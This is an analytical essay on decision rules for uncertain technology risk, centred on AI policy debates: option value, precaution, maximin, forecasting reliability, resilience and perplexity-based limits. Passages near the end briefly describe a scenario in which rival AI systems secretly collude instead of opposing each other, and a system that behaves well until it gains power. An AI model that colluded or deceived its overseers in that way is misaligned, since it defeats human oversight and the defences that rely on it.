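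Suppose a technology is worth +100 if it is safe and −400 if it is dangerous, there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and nobody can withdraw it after its release. Releasing it now has an expected value of (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 400), or 50, so we should release it if the choice is now or never. But suppose we can also wait a year, which reduces both the benefit and the harm by a tenth. If we will know by then whether it is dangerous, we will release it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 90, or 81. If we will learn nothing, waiting is worth 0.9 × 50, or 45, because we will face the same gamble with smaller stakes.

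The case for delay therefore depends on whether we would learn anything by waiting, though we needn't learn much. Suppose researchers use the year to run a test that never flags a safe technology but misses some dangerous ones. Waiting is better than going ahead if the test would detect more than about 14% of the dangerous ones. But if the delay reduced the value by more than about 44%, waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if we learned for certain whether the technology was dangerous.

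We can sometimes make this choice without a precise probability. If a year's delay would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 2.4%. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 5% and 40% therefore knows that waiting is better, even though they can't tell whether going ahead now would be good or bad on balance, since its value could be anything from +75 to −100.

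The result also depends on the release being irreversible. If people could discover the danger through use and withdraw the technology after losing only 40, going ahead at once would be worth 86, and waiting would be a mistake. This is roughly Cowen's case for making AI safe by using it. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die while regulators study a drug that could have helped them.

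### A speed limit for new technology

We can learn about a technology by using it, because wider use reveals its effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad, and it can't scale back down. Using the technology risks making a dangerous one widespread, while waiting postpones the benefits of a good one.

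The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks. It may not bear all the harm if the technology is bad, or it may get more than its share of the gains if the technology is good. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned, or exactly what it wants.

Koh and Sanguanmoo considered many possible rules, including taxes and fixed limits on scale, and proved that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the regulator the best possible guarantee. This is a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap to match how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. The firm may go more slowly.

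If the firm stays at the limit, society does as well as it would with the regulator in charge. If the firm goes more slowly, it presumably has a reason, such as a worrying test result or the hope of learning more first. Because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, society would also rather avoid any risk that makes the firm hesitate. So whatever the firm knows, society does at least as well as it would under the regulator's direct control. The regulator can't guarantee a better outcome, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

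They also proved that, if there are finitely many possible scales, every other rule that gives this guarantee would tempt the regulator to replace it later. This matters in practice because a firm that expects the rules to change may rush or hold back to influence the new ones.

The theorem doesn't show that the limit should be low. If there is little evidence of danger, the regulator's own best pace may be fast. In 2023, many public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that call looks premature in hindsight. They say more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that building them has taught people a great deal.

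The model also assumes that the regulator starts with a probability that the technology is bad, so it is of limited use to anyone who thinks no such probability is available. It includes only one firm, which obeys the limit, so it doesn't cover Cowen's worry that a country that slows down will fall behind China. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

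In an extension, they allow a bad technology to become good over time as people develop safeguards. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if we learn nothing about whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a year of safety research halves the chance of danger to 5% but doesn't show whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting is then worth (0.95 × 90) − (0.05 × 360), or 67.5, compared with 50 for going ahead now.

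### Choosing by the worst case

If we have no usable probabilities, we need another way to choose. One well-known rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of releasing the technology is −400 and the worst outcome of abandoning it is 0, so someone who followed maximin would never release it untested, even if the benefit were a million instead of 100.

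The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simple example of how maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, can lead to a bad choice. One option yields 7 or 6, and the other yields 15 or 5. Under maximin we would choose the first because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if we knew that the second had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

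The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. We have no probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the ones we have.
2. We care relatively little about what we could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rules out could have unacceptable results.
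4. The outcomes we are considering are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. Most homeowners care much less about saving the premium than about not losing everything in a fire.

With a powerful new technology, the second condition is usually the hardest to meet. If AI could cure most diseases, someone with a fatal disease would care a great deal about the possible gain and may find the guaranteed minimum, a world without the cure, unacceptable. Someone who is healthy, comfortable and afraid of human extinction may think all four conditions hold. Gardiner says that people who argue about precautions against climate change mostly disagree about whether the conditions are met, and the same seems true of AI.

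Cautious people can also disagree about which choice is the cautious one. In an example of Hansson's, a lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding an iron compound would save it. The iron would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. The table shows the value of each result:

| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
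|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin we would do nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to minimize the most we could lose by choosing wrongly. Adding iron could leave us at most 5 worse off than doing nothing, while doing nothing could leave us 7 worse off than adding it, so under this rule we would add the iron. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, while defenders of minimax regret reply that a missed chance to save the lake should count too.

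Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both rules as forms of precaution, along with a milder one called Γ-maximin, in which we use a range of probabilities and choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. With a 5% to 40% chance of danger, the lowest expected value is −100 for going ahead now, 0 for abandoning the technology, and 54 for waiting a year and learning the truth, so we would wait. Γ-maximin seems a more sensible kind of caution, because it takes some account of what we know and doesn't require us to give up everything that could go wrong.

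*There is no core to precaution* makes a more basic criticism of Gardiner, that no single rule can capture what careful people do. It describes a few practices from navigation that together fit our intuitions about precaution better than his principle does.

### The precautionary principle

Governments and campaigners usually appeal to a *precautionary principle* instead of a formal rule. Governments adopted a weak version at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists agreed on a strong version at the Wingspread conference centre in 1998. They held that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, and that the activity's supporters should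 bear the burden of proof.

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepted the weak version but argued that the strong one forbids every option, including inaction and precaution itself. If regulators test a new drug for years, they protect people from its side effects, but other people may die without it. If a country bans nuclear power, it will probably burn more coal. The cost of a regulation can also lead to deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people tend to be less healthy. Each year, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million and might have saved as few as six lives. By one disputed estimate, spending that much on regulation could lead to about 30 deaths.

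Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems usable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear new technologies more than familiar dangers, and losses bother them more than missed gains. A ban on genetically modified food can therefore look cautious even if cheaper, healthier crops would have saved lives in poor countries.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that he attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Defenders cite the European Environment Agency's case histories as evidence. These are too selective to show this, but the reply doesn't depend on them, because a precaution can create new risks and still reduce the total. A fire door, for example, occasionally injures someone's fingers but still makes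 a building safer.

The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a requirement of proportionality to the precautionary principle. A precaution must not be worse than the harm it prevents, and it should have as few side effects as possible. The principle then no longer forbids everything, but it now requires us to compare the risks on each side, as Sunstein wanted.

He also thought the weak version was too obvious for any reasonable person to reject. Yet people who raise the unpredictability objection reject it whenever they conclude that nobody should take precautions because nobody can foresee what a technology will do. The weak version doesn't specify which precautions to take, but it does rule out that inference. Steel argues that it also rules out relying on a method that needs probabilities to produce an answer, if the result is inaction.

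### Disagreement about how uncertain we are

Rules for uncertain cases are hard to apply when people can't agree on which cases are uncertain. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, describes this problem in the debate over whether AI systems can suffer. Some philosophers want to protect any system whose chance of being conscious is high enough, but estimates of that chance are so unreliable that we often can't tell whether a system qualifies. Others want to avoid building any system whose consciousness is uncertain, but people disagree about which systems those are. Some are confident that current language models aren't conscious, while others think the question is open.

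McClelland suggests that researchers could ask whether an AI has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, which is easier to answer than whether it is conscious. If it has no such states, it can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, sharks lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can conclude that they don't experience colour even if we don't know whether they experience anything.

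People who disagree about a probability can often still agree on what to do. In the example of the year's delay, someone who puts the chance of danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% should both wait, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The disagreement would matter if one of them put the chance at 1%, because that person should go ahead at once.

### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God even if we think God probably doesn't exist. Belief requires a finite sacrifice, while the possible reward is infinite, and any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs a finite sacrifice. The usual objection is that there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe for the sake of a reward. With infinite stakes on both sides, we can no longer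 use the calculation to decide whether to believe.

All the arguments for caution in this section can go wrong if they count any catastrophe that someone can describe. Anyone could then make the worst case under maximin as bad as they like, and the expected loss as large. For example, a physicist's next experiment might destroy the universe, but cancelling it might prevent the one discovery that could save the universe. If there is no evidence for either possibility, Hansson's test of alternative effects rules out both arguments.

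In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) argues that we should accept weaker evidence for graver harms only after a threat has met a minimum standard of evidence. His example is the fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health. The feared harm is serious and would affect a great many people, but it doesn't seem to have any credible scientific basis, so we don't consider its size.

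Doubts about a model that forecasts disaster can seem to justify worrying less, because the forecast may be wrong, or worrying more, because things could turn out worse than the model predicts. Hopster argues that these are doubts about different claims. Suppose scientists think the North Sea could rise by at most one metre this century. If they come to doubt the evidence that it could rise that far, they should worry less about a one-metre rise. If they come to doubt that one metre is the limit, they should also consider a rise of two metres. So we should ask which claim is uncertain before treating uncertainty as a reason for calm or alarm.

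A risk can be improbable without being far-fetched. A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth in any given year, but geologists have found craters from earlier impacts, and astronomers can search for the next one. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs likewise relied on reasoning that other chemists could check. Risks like these have some support beyond the fact that nobody can rule them out, and we can learn more about them or reduce them. A far-fetched risk has no such support, however large the imagined harm.

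Hopster accepts that the boundary is vague, with clear cases on either side. For cases in between, it often makes sense to do a small investigation before taking a large precaution, as physicists did when they checked whether their accelerators could destroy the Earth.

People sometimes dismiss worries about AI as a version of Pascal's wager. The comparison is fair if someone admits that the chance of disaster is tiny and relies on the size of the stakes. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% isn't arguing like Pascal, because most people would take precautions against a 10% chance of dying, even if no one else were at risk. A critic can reply that too little evidence supports the 10% estimate, and they would then have to examine that evidence together.

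## Whether governments should act on risks they cannot estimate

People can take precautions for themselves on a hunch, but a government that forces precautions on others owes them reasons they could accept. The strongest current version of the unpredictability objection is based on this duty. The objection is only that nobody's estimate of the danger from AI is good enough to justify restricting what other people build and use, so even someone who privately fears that AI will kill everyone can accept it.

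Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of their examples is restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and change. Many people and companies benefit from these models, and a government that restricts them has to explain why those people and companies should make the sacrifice. If it relies on a forecaster's estimate that the risk is 10%, the forecaster has to be able to explain that number. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them in their own decisions.

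### Where the estimates come from

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with a record of similar cases, a theory, or only their own judgment.

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of past drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on which group they compare him with, and that is good enough for their business. People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

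Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly by theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can work out how often to expect one larger than any on record. Scientists can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but that assumption is shaky, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the system.

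That leaves judgment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose short-run forecasts of AI progress turned out badly, also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, and report these answers:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
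| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of the 75th-percentile expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100, even though participants had months to persuade each other. The reasons they wrote down were much like anyone's speculation. Some thought an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

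This is a good reason to distrust any single number in the table, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. Even the superforecasters' median estimate is about 1 in 260, and no regulator would let an airliner take off with that chance of crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that regulators know how often airliners crash, while the 1 in 260 is a guess that may be far too high.

### Whether a good record makes a forecaster trustworthy

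We often trust people who can't fully explain their judgments if they have usually been right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy doesn't justify the same trust for rare disasters, using an example of two imaginary forecasters, F and G. F always gives an event's true probability. G does too, but never gives less than 1%. F and G forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

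F is the better forecaster, but G errs on only about one event in a hundred, and never by more than one percentage point. F's average advantage is therefore tiny, while individual scores vary a lot by luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under the logarithmic scoring rule, a common way to grade forecasts, each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. Under the Brier score, another common rule, each would need to make about a trillion. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

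That conclusion is too strong. Most of the forecasts in the example are about events that aren't rare, and these add noise without helping to tell F from G. We would learn much more by looking only at the events to which G gives 1%. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five in a thousand such events will happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. A larger error is easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance that none would happen was only about 5%.

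So we can catch people who habitually exaggerate unlikely dangers if they make enough forecasts about such dangers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that we can't check an estimate of human extinction in the same way, and that skill at other forecasts may not carry over to it. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would have little reason to believe them.

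They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens also receives an unlimited penalty, which they think encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range. This last point is doubtful, because a forecaster who finds 0.01% and 2% equally credible has an overall probability of about 1% and should report that.

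In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, which they find less persuasive. They think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their own estimates. That is a fair way to assign the burden of proof for a law, but it doesn't help determine how large the danger is.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor conclude

They think governments should act on extinction risk but reject policies that seem compelling only if the risk is urgent and serious, notably restrictions on AI development. Governments should choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and should respond faster to new evidence. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

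A reader argued in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why a policy should have to help if the risk is negligible, but not have to help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor later gave reasons for their claim, including that restrictions would leave a few companies in control of AI and deprive defenders of useful tools. These reasons are predictions about how companies, governments and criminals will behave, and they have no better reference class or theory to support them than the predictions of disaster do.

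Narayanan and Kapoor could drop the claim and rely on the burden of proof alone. But the principle about controversial beliefs can also count against leaving a technology alone. Suppose a man wants to store an untested explosive in a shed beside a school. If the town lets him, it exposes the children to danger because of *his* belief that the explosive is stable, a belief their parents could reasonably reject. Governments often put the burden of proof on the person creating the risk, as when they make drug companies test a medicine before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators know from experience that untested drugs often hurt people, but they still need to explain why governments owe a justification to the people who would benefit from AI and not to the people it would endanger.

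Forecasters instead argue that numbers make people accountable. Everyone in this argument makes claims about the future, and words such as "negligible" mean very different things to different people. If Narayanan and Kapoor estimated how much restrictions would raise the risk, others could compare their estimate with rival ones and see whether they changed it as evidence came in. In December 2021, for example, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%, and the invasion began on the 24th. Anyone following the site could see opinion changing while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides.

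This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but it doesn't show that a government may restrict people because of them. Numbers can also cause confusion. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which others might consider high.

Another commenter pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and it can't learn that from a single probability of doom. For an asteroid, we can estimate what would happen if nobody did anything. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger themselves and also try to make their products reliable. Two forecasters who both put the probability of doom at 5% may disagree about whether a given law would help.

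### Risks that research could rule out

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if it might turn out to be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, early that year astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning a disaster in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developers or users. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

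*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to advance very fast, rejects this distinction. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

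The reply also quotes Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 about the new coronavirus. He described "growthers", who extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic, and "base-raters", who thought the world was hard to model and the worst outcomes unlikely, "even if they cannot exactly say why." He didn't choose between them, but said that his concerns were rising. The base-raters reasoned much as Cowen did about AI three years later. In this case, people who waited for more certainty waited too long, though one pandemic doesn't show that extending a curve is usually right.

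The asteroid is also an odd example to use against worrying, because astronomers ruled out the danger by taking a 2% chance seriously enough to keep measuring. The fact that research might show a risk is zero is a reason to do the research, and Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund more of it.

### Preparing for harm without predicting it

Their main alternative to restricting AI is *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They take the idea from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who distinguished four ways to govern a new technology. Each has a difficulty when governments apply it to AI:

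| Approach | What a government does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Estimates the likelihood and size of a harm, then regulates accordingly | Risks are hard to establish before release |
| Precaution | Restricts the technology until it knows more | Risks are hard to establish before release |
| Liability | Makes whoever caused the harm pay for it | Causes are hard to prove, and fear of lawsuits can stop useful work |
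| Resilience | Prepares in advance to limit the damage | Some harms leave no chance to recover |

A hospital that keeps paper copies of its records can continue treating patients when its computers fail. Its manager doesn't need to predict whether a criminal, a flood or a bad software update will cause the failure. This makes resilience unusually well suited to technologies whose uses nobody can foresee.

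Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whatever happens with AI. They want governments to hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, build early warning systems and help defenders use AI themselves. But they admit that some of their other recommendations, such as encouraging competition and the open release of models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. They also say a policy should suit a range of estimates, and open release doesn't clearly pass that test. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed course could only stop future releases.

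In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor use computer security as evidence that resilience works. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. People responded by building safer browsers, paying outsiders to report flaws and testing software automatically, rather than by restricting access to computers. For years, some of the automatic tools have been far better than people at finding certain flaws. Criminals can use them for free, but defenders have gained more from them. The same approach could work against biological weapons, since an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

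Some people who care mainly about international competition also support resilience. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy. If so, governments needn't choose between preparing for accidents and keeping up with China, though Cowen's argument about slowing down might imply that they must.

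### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded

Narayanan and Kapoor have never claimed that the future of AI is easy to foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) has a section near the start headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure by themselves. They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if anyone develops and deploys AI in the next decade that can learn, adapt and work independently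 as well as the best people. They don't expect this to happen. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan made a similar exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

In their 2026 essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he decides that it isn't, partly because its abilities surprise even its developers, and thinks this justifies extraordinary government action. Thompson therefore treats unpredictability as a reason *for* restrictions.

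Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They now say that precaution is sometimes warranted, though it needs a stronger justification. They also accept that restricting access to a powerful system may help briefly, because defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses first. But they think this can gain a few months at most, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. To gain more time, governments would have to control which models anyone may publish, and perhaps where researchers may work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop.

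They admit that governments have done little to improve resilience. Improving it requires many agencies, companies and local authorities to work together for years, while a president can restrict a company with one order. This weakens the case for resilience as an alternative to restriction, because a government can't justify allowing a risk by pointing to protections it hasn't built.

### Harms that resilience cannot absorb

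Resilience helps most with harms that people can survive, notice and learn from. A bank can lose money to a new kind of fraud, find out how it happened and block the next attempt. Even if the damage is great, the people and institutions that have to repair it are still there.

Human extinction is the clearest exception, because preparing for it can only mean preventing it or stopping a smaller disaster from growing into it. Stored food might save people after an asteroid strike, but it would be of little use against an opponent that was still trying to kill the survivors.

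Defences can also fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to use AI against attackers who use AI, and this should often work if the defenders' systems follow instructions. The AI Futures Project objects that if the systems on both sides are misaligned, there is no defence. In its scenario, American and Chinese systems that are supposed to oppose each other make a deal instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that companies would notice that a system was unreliable in less important jobs before trusting it with such power. This is plausible for clumsy errors, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

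Slow harms are hard to absorb for a different reason. Leaded petrol poisoned people for decades without any single event to prompt repairs. Resilience would have required someone to measure the lead early on, which they would have done only if they already suspected the harm.

### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know which changes it needs. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so change is slow and expensive. A city can move a planned motorway by redrawing a line on a map, but it can't know what the traffic will be like until people have built homes and businesses around the road.

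Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people could easily correct after finding a mistake, rather than trying to get better at prediction. His reasoning is close to that behind option value. It supports some parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's programme better than others, because a rule that companies must report accidents is easy to repeal but an open release can't be reversed.

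Bengio and colleagues describe a similar *evidence dilemma* in the International AI Safety Reports. Governments that act before the evidence is conclusive may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait, a danger may arrive before they are ready. AI makes the dilemma worse because developers can release several new systems in the time it takes researchers to study one.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence should guide policy, but warn that people can demand so much of it that governments never act, a tactic that tobacco and fossil fuel companies have used. With AI, the companies that would face regulation also control much of the evidence, since they decide what to study and publish. Casper and colleagues therefore propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such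 as requirements to register powerful models, document their risks and report incidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures. A government can justify them without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, because it only needs to show that it doesn't know and that finding out would be useful. The measures still impose costs on companies, and reports of past accidents give no warning of a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller ones.

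The economist Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason University, has argued that most early work on AI risk is wasted. He thinks people should generally wait until they can see what form a technology takes, because they usually deal with its problems better then. Someone writing air traffic rules in 1800, for example, would probably have written them for balloons. Funders can also invest their money in the meantime. A million dollars invested at 5% a year becomes about $4.3 million in thirty years, and by then researchers would know much more about what to spend it on.

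The AI Futures Project replies that people more often regret starting late than starting early. Its examples include antibiotic resistance, government debt and the shortage of housing in big cities. Hanson could fairly answer that people already knew what the problem was in these cases. His argument is strongest when a technology is far off and its form is unknown. It is much weaker once there are working systems to study, and it has no force against preparations that take many years, such as training experts. Waiting also works only if the signal to begin comes early enough.

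### Rules for uses and rules for capabilities

If nobody can foresee how people will use a technology, governments could wait for the uses to appear and regulate those. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued for this in 2024, when California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic misuse and accidents. Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because a motor's maker can't know what every customer will build with it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it applied to models according to their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings.

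Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask an AI for much the same persuasive email as a salesman would. The criminal's request is harmful because of what he plans to do with the email. They therefore think that email filters and secure browsers are better protection than a model that refuses to write persuasively.

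Rules about how a technology is used work well when the users are identifiable and have something to lose, like hospitals and banks, but they work badly against people who already intend to break the law. They may also come too late if a system does harm inside the company that built it, before anyone has put it to use. Both cases require rules for the capability itself, and setting those rules requires a way to measure it.

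SB 1047 measured models by the computing power used to train them and by its cost. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare models by another measure, *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. A model that predicted every continuation correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1, and a model that was always choosing between two equally likely continuations would have a perplexity of 2. Pachocki argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from prediction, so progress in prediction should indicate when to expect new abilities.

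Pachocki proposed that companies across the industry agree not to pass a certain limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can understand and monitor AI systems well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He expects major new abilities soon, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that companies may not be testing for them. He also expects existing ways of checking AI systems to become less reliable. A week later, his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

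Pachocki, like Thompson, treats unpredictability as a reason for limits. His proposed limit depends on whether people can monitor the next system, so it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. It also largely avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about public justification, as long as companies adopt it voluntarily. If a government made it compulsory, companies that refused could fairly ask why the limit was set at that level.

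Average error per token is hard to compare between companies because their models divide text differently. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, which may be whole words or parts of words. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If two models predict a page equally well, but one divides it into 500 tokens and the other into 750, the second model's average error per token will be a third lower, so it will seem closer to the limit. Companies could fix this by measuring the error per character on the same text.

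Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone. Developers keep learning to get more from the same computing power, so a limit on it would gradually allow more capable systems.

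A company could also stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. Companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out plans without making it better at predicting text.
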